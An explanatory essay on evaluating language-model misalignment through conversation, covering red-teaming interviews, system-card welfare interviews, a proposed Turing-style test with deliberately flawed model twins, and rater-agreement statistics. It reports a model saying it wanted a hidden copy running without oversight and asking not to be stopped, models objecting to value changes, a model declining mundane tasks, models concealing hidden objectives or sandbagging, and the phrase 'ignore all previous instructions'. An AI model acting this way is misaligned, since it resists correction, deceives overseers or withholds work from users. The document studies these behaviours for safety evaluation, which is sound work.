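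Many interviewees rely on classifiers or other language models to decide which attacks succeeded, partly because there can be far too many chats for people to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Others found human raters hard to recruit.

The range of expertise was also narrow. All 22 had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one pointed out that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. Ganguli and colleagues had raised the same problem four years earlier.

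This sample probably understates how much red teaming is done through conversation. The researchers looked for people with public datasets or papers, and a list of single prompts is easier to publish and reuse than a conversation. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part, and companies keep much of their red teaming confidential. Anthropic, for example, still hires crowdworkers for adversarial testing. Two interviewees also noted that a model that refuses a request at first may fail later in the conversation.

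### Long expert interviews

Developers have also begun to publish much longer conversations, held by specialists. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes interviews with the model by an outside research group, a psychiatrist and Anthropic staff. They mainly concerned the model's welfare and character, including whether it might have experiences that matter morally, what it thinks of its situation and how stable its personality is. Some of the findings bear on alignment, although the interviewers weren't trying to bring out misaligned behaviour. A tester who was trying to do so could use the same format.

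The outside group, Eleos AI Research, studies the possible welfare of AI systems. It held 259 manual interviews with two intermediate versions of the model and also ran automated tests. The model readily talked as though it had experiences but usually added that it couldn't verify its reports. It was also much less suggestible on these topics than Claude Opus 4, an earlier model.

Eleos's automated tests produced the most important finding for alignment. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these stated preferences only weakly predicted which ones it chose. For example, it tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. If a model's statements about harmless tasks are a poor guide to its choices, a tester shouldn't put much weight on its assurance that it would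 never deceive a user. The model Eleos tested may simply have poor knowledge of its own tendencies, so the finding doesn't show that it was lying.

The psychiatrist spent around 20 hours with an early version of the model, in thirty-minute sessions three or four times a week. The approach was psychodynamic, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind a person's behaviour and encourages them to say whatever comes to mind. The model could draw on everything said within a block of four to six hours, but not on anything from earlier blocks, so the 20 hours amounted to three to five long conversations.

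The psychiatrist described a relatively healthy personality with good impulse control. The model's main concerns were loneliness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a felt need to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist noted no unethical or antisocial behaviour and expected the model to be conscientious and self-critical. This is mildly reassuring about alignment, but the sessions gave the model little occasion to misbehave. Anthropic's most worrying incidents with early versions happened while the model was working with tools, not talking about itself. The psychiatrist also found the model compulsively compliant and attuned to the therapist's every word, so it may give whatever answer the interviewer seems to hope for.

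After the sessions, the psychiatrist wrote a fixed test with 75 control prompts and 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to trigger eight psychological defences, such as denial or rationalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies and found a defence in 15% of Claude Opus 4's, 11% of Opus 4.1's, 4% of Opus 4.5's, 4% of Opus 4.6's, and 2% of Mythos Preview's.

The test let the psychiatrist compare models without spending 20 hours on each, but it is already close to its ceiling. If the percentages refer to the 400 charged prompts, Opus 4.6 showed a defence about 16 times and Mythos Preview about 8 times. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so the test can't reliably separate the two newest models, although it clearly separates both from Opus 4.

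### Interviews with internal documents

A model usually has little information about how its developer trained it or how people use it. Anthropic researchers therefore held three interviews in which they gave Mythos Preview internal documents about its development, relevant technical papers and a draft of the system card. The model could also ask a researcher questions. At the end of each interview, the researchers asked whether it agreed with the concerns it had raised in the other two.

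The model was broadly positive about its situation, including red teaming and its eventual replacement by a newer model. In at least two of the interviews, it said it would not consent to undisclosed changes to its values or behaviour. It also objected to training in faulty environments, where a model can earn rewards by exploiting a bug, because such training might change its values in ways it didn't endorse.

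A model's answers about being tested, corrected and replaced bear on alignment because developers need to be able to do all three. A model that objected to all of them would be concerning. But agreement in an interview is weak evidence of alignment, because agreeing is easy and a model that intended to resist would have good reason to do it.

Three interviews are also very few. In this set, the model's estimate of the chance that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) ranged from 5% to 40%. By the same calculation as for test items, a behaviour that never appears in three independent interviews could still occur in up to 63% of interviews, compared with about 1.2% for one that never appears in 259.

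### Interviews in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the three interviews with internal documents for Mythos 5 in June and for Mythos 5.1 in September, and the answers were similar. Mythos 5.1 rated its situation at 5 out of 7 in all three interviews. It said it would accept monitoring, red teaming, being paused and being modified, as well as retirement if Anthropic preserved its weights (the numbers that make up the model). It said it would not consent to training that taught it to deceive users, or to covert steering of its values. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the November card's welfare assessment.

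The information interviewers give a model can change its answers. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that this model put its chance of being a moral patient at 41%, but at 15–35% once it had the draft system card and internal documents. A model with more information may give a better-founded answer, but it may also be repeating the views of the people who wrote the documents.

The statements in the June card that bear most directly on alignment came from a different kind of conversation, therapy sessions that Anthropic had an automated investigator hold with Mythos 5. Under sustained pressure, the model sometimes expressed views very different from those in its interviews. In one transcript it said it felt drawn to having a hidden copy of itself that would run without Anthropic's oversight. In another it asked Anthropic not to stop running it. When Anthropic added its usual interview questions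 to the end of three such transcripts, the model gave more negative answers than in the ordinary interviews.

Anthropic chose these three transcripts as illustrations and describes such changes of character as rare in its audits, so the transcripts don't show how often users would see anything similar. A model can also say it wants a hidden copy without trying to make one. Still, a short interview with the same model would have given a tester a more reassuring picture of its attitude to oversight.

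Anthropic also questioned earlier versions of Mythos 5, saved at different points in training. Each got the same 35 questions so that their answers would be easy to compare. All ten interviews with the last of these versions ended with the model declining a hypothetical offer of full control over its deployment. None of the versions saved after the initial stage of training demanded rights or power, but they warned that their acceptance might be a product of training.

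### Following up an unexpected answer

A fixed list of questions makes answers comparable, but the questions can't be adapted to the answers. If each reply leaves only three sensible follow-up questions, a ten-question conversation could take 3^9, or 19,683, different courses from the same opening. That is too many to write in advance, but a tester only needs to choose the next question after each reply. An automated investigator can do this too, as the therapy sessions with Mythos 5 show.

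The Red Team benchmark lost this ability when it turned conversations into fixed items. The original testers chose their words in response to chatbots from 2022. A current model gets those same words no matter how it replies, and no tester is there to notice a strange answer.

Eleos's work on Mythos Preview shows how useful following up can be. In interviews, the model said it would do some tasks only reluctantly, and one version volunteered the example of what Eleos calls "corporate positivity-speak". Eleos then ran automated tests of this. The model wrote such text without protest when instructed to, but it declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether the work got done. It did not do this with other mundane work. A standard set of harmless requests would have shown only that the model complied.

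## The Turing-style test for misalignment

Someone has to read the transcript of a free-form conversation to decide whether the model behaved badly, and readers in the 2022 red-teaming study often disagreed. In the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and then names the human. This avoids the problem because the experimenter knows which is which, so every verdict is either right or wrong. A misalignment test could use the same format, with two models as the witnesses.

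### Turing's game in practice

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which one was human, how confident they were and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

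| System | Instructions | All games | Students | Online workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Turing set a relative standard. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, he asked whether interrogators would go wrong "as often" as in a game where a man pretends to be a woman. Jones and Bergen use a simpler standard, in which a machine passes if interrogators can't pick out the human more often than chance, and both models with the persona passed. A score near 50% could also mean that the interrogators weren't trying, so the researchers included ELIZA. Interrogators usually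 saw through it, which shows they could spot a weak imitation.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. If they had noticed no difference between it and a person, they would have picked it about half the time. They evidently noticed a difference but took it as a sign of humanity. Someone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right in 73% of those games.

The interrogators' accuracy also varied with what they asked. They made small talk in 61% of games, and in half they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. When they explained their verdicts, they cited the witness's writing style more often than its knowledge or reasoning.

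### Why being taken for human is no evidence of good values

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing and, more narrowly, of its ability to deceive. Neither is a measure of values. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when the persona prompt told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, but there is no reason to think the prompt made it kinder or more honest.

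A model that always told the truth would do badly. In 19% of games, interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human, and a model that admitted to being an AI would lose. But passing is not evidence of misalignment, since the experimenters had told the model to convince people that it was human. Because some humans are dishonest, even a model that imitated a human perfectly could be dishonest too.

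### The moral Turing test

In 2000 the philosophers Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed restricting the conversation in a Turing test to morality. If interrogators can't tell the machine from a person when both discuss moral questions, the machine counts as a moral agent. The test is attractive because nobody needs to settle which theory of ethics is correct before running it. The philosophers also considered a version in which judges compare descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with any clues to their identity removed.

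They saw that a machine might fail either version by being recognisably better than a person. They therefore suggested a comparative test, in which the judge says whether the machine or the human is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

Arnold and Scheutz objected in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for a moral test, even when judges compare actions instead of words. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges, by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning, or by matching ordinary human conduct when it was capable of better. The comparative test removes the penalty for being better than a person, but it doesn't help with deception. They wanted verification instead, which meant designing systems so that people can inspect their reasoning and reliably predict from it what they will do. That would be better evidence than a conversation,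 but nobody can yet provide it for a large language model.

Bohn (2024) argues in *The Moral Turing Test* that passing the test is sufficient for acting morally, though a machine that fails might still act morally. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot published a reply, and Bohn answered it with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

Part of this disagreement is about what passing the test is supposed to show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three readings of Turing's original test. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if you think. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine has, or at least can imitate, the relevant features of a thinking brain. On the third, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing. Bohn's defence seems closest to a behaviourist reading of morality. Someone testing alignment needs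 the inductive reading, because they care about how the model will behave after the test. Deception is a serious objection to that reading, since a good model and a deceptive one can produce the same evidence.

### An experiment with moral judgements

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both the identification test and the comparative one, but without the conversation. Participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a group of 68 but took GPT-4's first answer each time. They recruited 299 American adults and analysed the responses of 286.

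Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and intelligence, and found no clear difference in compassion, bias or emotion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Between 58% and 82% answered correctly, depending on the pair, and the average was 71%. Four in five participants got more than half of their pairs right, so GPT-4 failed the identification test.

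The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were longer on average (405 characters against 324). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, also attributes the higher ratings to style. If so, style influenced both the identifications and the ratings, and neither cleanly measured moral reasoning.

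Even without that problem, the experiment would not have tested conduct. Someone planning a robbery could still write a good paragraph on why robbery is wrong. Aharoni and colleagues studied how people perceive an AI's moral judgements, and they don't claim to have measured how GPT-4 would act.

### Two models, one with a planted flaw

The misalignment version of the Turing test replaces the question "which one is human?" with "which one is misaligned?" The experimenters must create the misalignment themselves so that the question has a correct answer.

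The experimenters would start with two copies of one model and train a flaw into the first, such as a habit of hiding its own mistakes from users. They would give the second copy the same amount of training on harmless material. Before the test, they would confirm that the flaw appears in the intended situations and that the two copies score about equally on standard benchmarks. An interrogator would talk to both copies, shown in random order, for a fixed time, knowing that one has a flaw but not what it is. The interrogator would then say which copy is flawed and why. The experiment would need many interrogators and several flaws.

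The harmless training matters because an interrogator may notice that a model is odd without detecting any misalignment. Extra training of any kind can change a model's tone or the length of its answers, and Aharoni's participants could identify GPT-4 partly from such features. Asking for the interrogator's reason is a second safeguard, since a correct choice made because "B used more bullet points" shouldn't count as detecting misalignment.

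In Turing's game, a score of 50% means that the machine succeeded. In this test, the experimenters know that one model is flawed, so a score near 50% means that the interrogators couldn't find the flaw through conversation alone.

Nobody appears to have published a run of this exact design, in which human interrogators have only the conversation to go on. The closest experiment is in *Who's the Evil Twin?* by Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025). One team produced pairs of near-identical models, one of them compromised, and another team tried to identify the compromised one. But the second team also received hints, and in most of the language-model rounds it could examine the models' internals. In one round the compromised model had learned to claim that incurable diseases have cures, and the hint was to ask for a story about a person with cancer. That model's stories were more likely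 to end happily. The team also found that only the compromised model contained an add-on module that fine-tuning can leave behind, which identifies the altered model without revealing anything about its behaviour. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditing a language model effectively requires some hint about where the flaw lies. They describe what each method found in these rounds but don't report the percentage of correct choices.

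The side-by-side format works with ordinary participants. *HAL* (2026) asked 69 people to chat with two hidden models and say which seemed more human. Each person made five comparisons, after at least two turns with each model. They could also answer "tie", but a misalignment test should not allow this because its scoring depends on a forced choice.

Several findings suggest that scores will be modest. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that people detect deception barely above chance. In the same study, a language model was better than people at rewriting deceptive statements so that an automated lie detector labeled them true. Asking the model directly may not help either. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models with a hidden objective and instructions to conceal it consistently denied having one, unless the researchers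 had trained them to confess. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team was given five models, some of which hid their abilities, and classified only one correctly in the first phase.

### Sixty correct choices out of 100

Suppose 100 interrogators each talk to one pair, and 60 of them name the flawed model. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 0.049, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. The interrogators' true accuracy may be barely better than chance or more than two-thirds.

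Even the conclusion that the interrogators did better than chance is shaky. That interval relies on an approximation, and an exact calculation shows that a fair coin would land at least this far from 50 in either direction 5.7% of the time, just above the customary 5% threshold. If the true rate is 60%, an experiment needs about 194 interrogators for an 80% chance of a significant result. If every interrogator talks to the same pair, the interval doesn't measure how well they would do with a different flaw.

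Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, converts the score into a measure of sensitivity called d′ (d-prime). Imagine that each conversation leaves the interrogator with some level of suspicion. For the clean model, this level varies from conversation to conversation around a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For the flawed model it varies in the same way around a mean of d′. The interrogator names whichever model arouses more suspicion. The difference between the two levels has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so if both levels follow a normal distribution, the probability of a correct choice is

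P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for d′ gives √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.60) = 1.414 × 0.253 = 0.36. On average, then, the flawed model seems more suspicious by about a third of a standard deviation, and the two distributions overlap almost completely. The confidence interval for d′ runs from 0.01 to 0.73.

Other results look like this on the same scale:

| Correct choices | d′ | Example |
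| --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | −0.87 | Picking the human over GPT-4.5 with a persona |
| 50% | 0 | Guessing |
| 60% | 0.36 | The imaginary experiment |
| 71% | 0.78 | Picking out GPT-4's moral passages |
| 90% | 1.81 | |

A negative value like the one for GPT-4.5 would be especially worrying in a misalignment test, because it would mean interrogators consistently trusted the flawed model more than the clean one. This could easily happen if the flaw were a tendency to flatter.

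The formula applies to a flaw that leaves a faint trace in every conversation. But a flawed model might instead behave exactly like its twin in most conversations and reveal the flaw unmistakably in a fraction *q* of them. Interrogators would then be right in that fraction and guess in the rest, for a score of *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, or (1 + *q*)/2. A score of 60% therefore also fits a flaw that is obvious in one conversation out of five and invisible in the rest. More skilled interrogators would help to detect a faint trace, but detecting a flaw that rarely appears would require more conversations or finding out what triggers it. The reasons that interrogators give for their answers would help to distinguish the two cases.

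### From a choice between two models to a verdict on one

A developer about to release a model has no otherwise identical, aligned model to compare it with. The interrogator must therefore judge a single model, which is harder for three reasons.

The interrogator no longer knows that there is a flaw to find. In the moral experiment, only seven of the 286 participants suspected a non-human author before they were told that a computer had written half of the passages. Once they knew, they picked out GPT-4's passages 71% of the time.

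Interrogators also differ in how readily they accuse. This hardly matters in a forced choice, since a suspicious person and a trusting one both have to name exactly one model. But when interrogators judge a single model, someone who calls every model misaligned will catch all the misaligned ones and wrongly accuse all the aligned ones. AI judges showed similar biases in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where nine models judged whether recorded spoken dialogues involved a machine. Several labelled most dialogues as purely human, while another labelled most as involving a machine. The nine models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for human judges.

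The single-model judgement therefore needs two numbers, a detection rate for misaligned models and a false-alarm rate for good ones. Sensitivity is d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate). A detection rate of 60% with a false-alarm rate of 40% gives a d′ of 0.51.

The last reason is that interrogators no longer have a second model for comparison. Those who picked correctly 60% of the time in the two-model test had a d′ of 0.36. Judging one model at a time, with no bias toward either answer, they would detect about 57% of flawed models and wrongly flag 43% of sound ones. So 60% correct in the two-model test does not mean 60% detection of a single flawed model.

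### What a clean verdict is worth

Take the slightly better interrogators, with 60% detection and 40% false alarms, and suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before anyone talks to it. The 10% is only an assumption for the sake of the example. Out of 1,000 such models, the interrogators would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
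| Not misaligned | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 580 models they clear, 40 (6.9%) are misaligned, so a clean verdict lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to about 7%. A flag raises it only to 14% (60 out of 420), and six out of seven flagged models are aligned.

Further interrogators help if their errors are independent. Each clean verdict multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, and each flag multiplies them by 1.5. To lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to below 1%, clean verdicts must outnumber flags by six. Since four in ten verdicts on a good model are false alarms, reaching that lead would take about 30 interrogations on average.

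But a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again, and further clean verdicts would then add very little. Better interrogators would help far more than additional ones. If an interrogator caught 95% of misaligned models and wrongly flagged 5% of aligned ones, a single clean verdict would lower the probability of misalignment to 0.6%.

### The argument from indistinguishability

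So far the test has been weak because people are poor detectors. A forum post, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, considers the opposite extreme, in which an extraordinarily good detector still finds nothing. The intuition is that an AI nobody could ever distinguish from a decent person would be as safe as that person.

The post defines a strong form of the Turing test. It supposes that for any human there could be a machine whose outputs no detector can tell apart from that human's. The detector may combine people and machines and use up to 10^30 computing operations. It compares many copies of the human with many copies of the machine over about a year of life, including when they are sleepy, tipsy or distracted.

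The post defines an AI system as aligned if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as continued human government would. The proof replaces people with their machine copies one at a time, starting at the top with someone such as the president of the United States. If a replacement made a detectable difference to the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the copy from the original. That contradicts the assumption, so no replacement makes a difference, and a world run entirely by copies turns out like one run by people. A second version starts with the best possible team of up to ten billion humans for some goal and replaces them in the same way. Neither version requires the individuals to be good, as long as the institution they form works well.

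The proof has some technical gaps. One is that it uses the whole world as a detector, which requires a lot of computation. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a common rough estimate, eight billion brains use up the allowance of 10^30 in about a day and a half. The post concedes that a world-sized detector is overkill and expects that a smaller one around each person would work nearly as well. Small differences could also accumulate. If each replacement changes the probability of some outcome by at most ε, then *N* replacements can change it by up to *N*ε, so with eight billion replacements even an ε of one in a billion gives no useful bound. A commenter makes a related point about grains of sand, which seem stable as they pile up one by one until there is an avalanche. The author replies that piles built from the same sand behave alike, but that answers the worry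 only if the copies are exact.

The main objection in the comments, which one participant credits to the user jimrandomh, is that a misaligned AI has a reason to imitate a human only during the test. One comment compares this to hiring a bank teller who passes a test of trustworthiness and then steals everything within reach. It would be odd to say that the teller had failed the test after all, because the test is supposed to identify thieves before they are hired.

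The author argues that an AI that acts differently when nobody is looking differs from the human it copies, so it never met the strong criterion, which covers all circumstances. The author treats the criterion as a mathematical property, like a building's centre of mass, which exists whether or not anyone has measured it. Critics answer that this makes the claim close to "aligned AI is aligned". The author disagrees because a human might also turn on people, and the criterion only requires the copy to do so with the same probability.

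The author also argues that deception is unlikely in a model built only to imitate. Developers could look for the smallest model that reproduces the person's behaviour, and a model that small would lack the capacity for exotic hidden plans. But nobody has shown that training finds such a model. A critic points out that the danger is greatest if developers start with a more capable model and train it down to human level, because the result might be either a successful imitator or a more capable system hiding its abilities.

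It is reasonable to argue that if an AI matched a human in every circumstance, replacing the human with the AI would change nothing. But that condition is hard to establish, because interrogators see only a few minutes of behaviour, in circumstances that the model may recognise as a test. Suppose a flawed model revealed its flaw in one conversation in a hundred. By the formula above, even perfect interrogators would identify it only 50.5% of the time, and an experiment would need about 78,000 conversations for an 80% chance of distinguishing that score from guessing. If a model misbehaved only outside tests, *q* would be zero during them, and the score would stay at 50% however many conversations the interrogators held.

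## How far raters agree

Unless experimenters have planted a flaw, an adversarial conversation has no answer key, so its result depends on who reads the transcript. If careful readers often disagree about whether a model misbehaved, a small difference between two models' scores may come from the readers rather than the models.

### From transcript to score

A rater reads the transcript and answers one or more questions about it. One rule turns the answers into a verdict, and another combines the verdicts of different raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. A single "yes" was enough to label the reply unsafe, whether the question was about promoting a brand or facilitating serious harm.

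Careful raters can reach different verdicts, often because the criterion is vague. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a model that received a request for fake news and wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The model complied, but hardly anyone would believe the story. The response counts as a failure if the criterion is compliance, but probably not if the criterion is plausible harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers the researchers reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

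Raters also know different things. Someone who can program can judge whether malicious code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Raters also have different values, so two people can understand a joke the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive.

Long conversations also make agreement harder. In one conversation from the 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, the chatbot helped at first, partly with invented information, and refused only at the end. A rater judging by the worst reply would flag this conversation, but one judging by the ending might not. A failure can also build up over many turns without any single reply being clearly bad, as when a model flatters its user a little more each time.

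### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of conversations on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high by luck alone. If both raters flag half of the conversations at random, they will agree about half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater flags a conversation. Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 100 conversations and agree on 80. Then *p*ₒ is 0.8, *p*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

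Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by averaging the agreement over all pairs of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can treat a 1 and a 2 as closer together than a 1 and a 5. Researchers often require a value of about 0.7, but this threshold is only a convention.

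### Agreement in 2022 and since

Ganguli and colleagues checked their testers' ratings by having three new reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks, 500 on their largest prompted model and 500 on their largest model trained with reinforcement learning. The reviewers used the testers' scale from 0 to 4 to rate how successfully the tester had made the assistant say something bad. Fleiss' kappa among the four raters (the tester and three reviewers) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester. They called this "poor to fair agreement". The low figures are not surprising, because the instructions deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

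Agreement varies widely across recent studies, even within one field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to prompts about mental health. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations and found an alpha of 0.77.

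Both groups of raters were professionals with a rubric, but their tasks differed. The psychiatrists scored eight broad factors on five-point scales. Bentley's clinicians filled in a form with 30 narrow items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. These clinicians also worked for the same company, practised beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

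Other studies are consistent with the idea that raters agree more on narrow questions. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), two annotators coded how AI agents responded to a misbehaving teammate, including whether a message attributed the problem to that teammate. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.89. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), online annotators had the harder job of identifying persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. Pairs of annotators agreed on 68% of yes/no questions, but kappa was only 0.27.

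### When failures are rare

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 conversations with a very well-behaved model. Each flags ten, and they have five in common:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A passes | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 990 of 1,000 conversations, or 99%. But raters who each flagged 1% of conversations at random would agree on 98.02% (0.01² + 0.99²), so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. Random flags would coincide on only about 0.1 conversations in 1,000, and theirs coincided on five, so the raters are not guessing. Still, each rater flags only half of the failures the other flags.

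That last figure is called positive agreement. It equals 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of conversations both raters flag, *b* is the number only the first rater flags, and *c* is the number only the second flags. Here it is 10/20, or 0.50. When failures are rare, kappa and positive agreement are nearly equal, so a low kappa at the ceiling is a reasonable sign that the raters don't agree about what counts as a failure.

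Some researchers prefer statistics that fall less when one verdict dominates, such as PABAK, which for two verdicts is 2*p*ₒ − 1, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the example, PABAK is 0.98 and AC1 is 0.99. But AC1 would still be 0.98 if the two raters had flagged ten conversations each and shared none. Nearly all of that value comes from the conversations that both raters passed, so when almost all conversations pass, AC1 can't show whether the raters recognise the same failures.

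Kappa's own weakness here is that it depends on a handful of cases. If the raters had shared seven flags instead of five, it would be 0.70, and with three it would be 0.29. The failure rate is just as sensitive. It is 0.5% if both raters must flag a conversation and 1.5% if one flag is enough. The same threefold difference separates a model that fails 0.6% of the time from one that fails 0.2% of the time.

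A study with rare failures should therefore publish the four counts in the table, along with positive agreement and kappa with a confidence interval. AC1 or PABAK can accompany them but shouldn't replace them. If no rater flags anything, kappa and alpha are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), the researchers could not calculate alpha for 13 of their 49 categories, and none of those 13 had a confirmed instance. In such cases the most useful numbers are the count of conversations the raters read and the upper bound on the failure rate.

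Rating a random tenth of the 1,000 conversations twice would cover only one or two of the 15 that either rater flagged. It is better to have a second rater read every flagged conversation, mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, and to correct for the unequal sampling.

The same pattern appears in real ratings. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful models' replies to adversarial prompts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. For four of the eight models, the agreement looked like this (AC2 is the version of AC1 for graded scales):

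| Model | Identical ratings | Alpha | AC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Raters gave identical ratings far more often for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Pixtral 12B, the most vulnerable of the older models, yet alpha was much lower for Claude. The researchers think that some models' replies are inherently ambiguous. A simpler explanation for Claude, though at most a partial one, is that its ratings clustered near the bottom of the scale, which left little variation for the raters to agree on. GPT-4o was also hard to attack, but it had the highest alpha. The alphas for individual models may also not be very stable. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the first four models, gives 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, while Ford and colleagues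 give 0.28.

### Error or real disagreement

Raters can judge some conversations twice to find errors. A rater who often contradicts their own earlier verdicts is inconsistent, whatever their values. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a coder labelled 65 turns twice. The coder's kappa with their own earlier labels was between 0.84 and 0.96 for every category except "Think Aloud", where it was 0.40. The coder's threshold for that category had shifted after a break.

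The disagreement in the DICES data is harder to dismiss as error. The researchers removed 19 of 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 all rated the same 350 conversations, whereas most studies of this kind use three to five raters per conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

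With those percentages, the official label would depend on who was on the panel. A majority of three randomly chosen Black raters would call the reply unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three randomly chosen White raters.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and the gaps are not always so large. Across 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender alone clearly predicted ratings after they adjusted for the other characteristics. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. For example, they estimate that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe.

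Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd with the company's own safety experts. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts also wrote the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying the company's policy more strictly, not just noticing dangers the crowd had missed.

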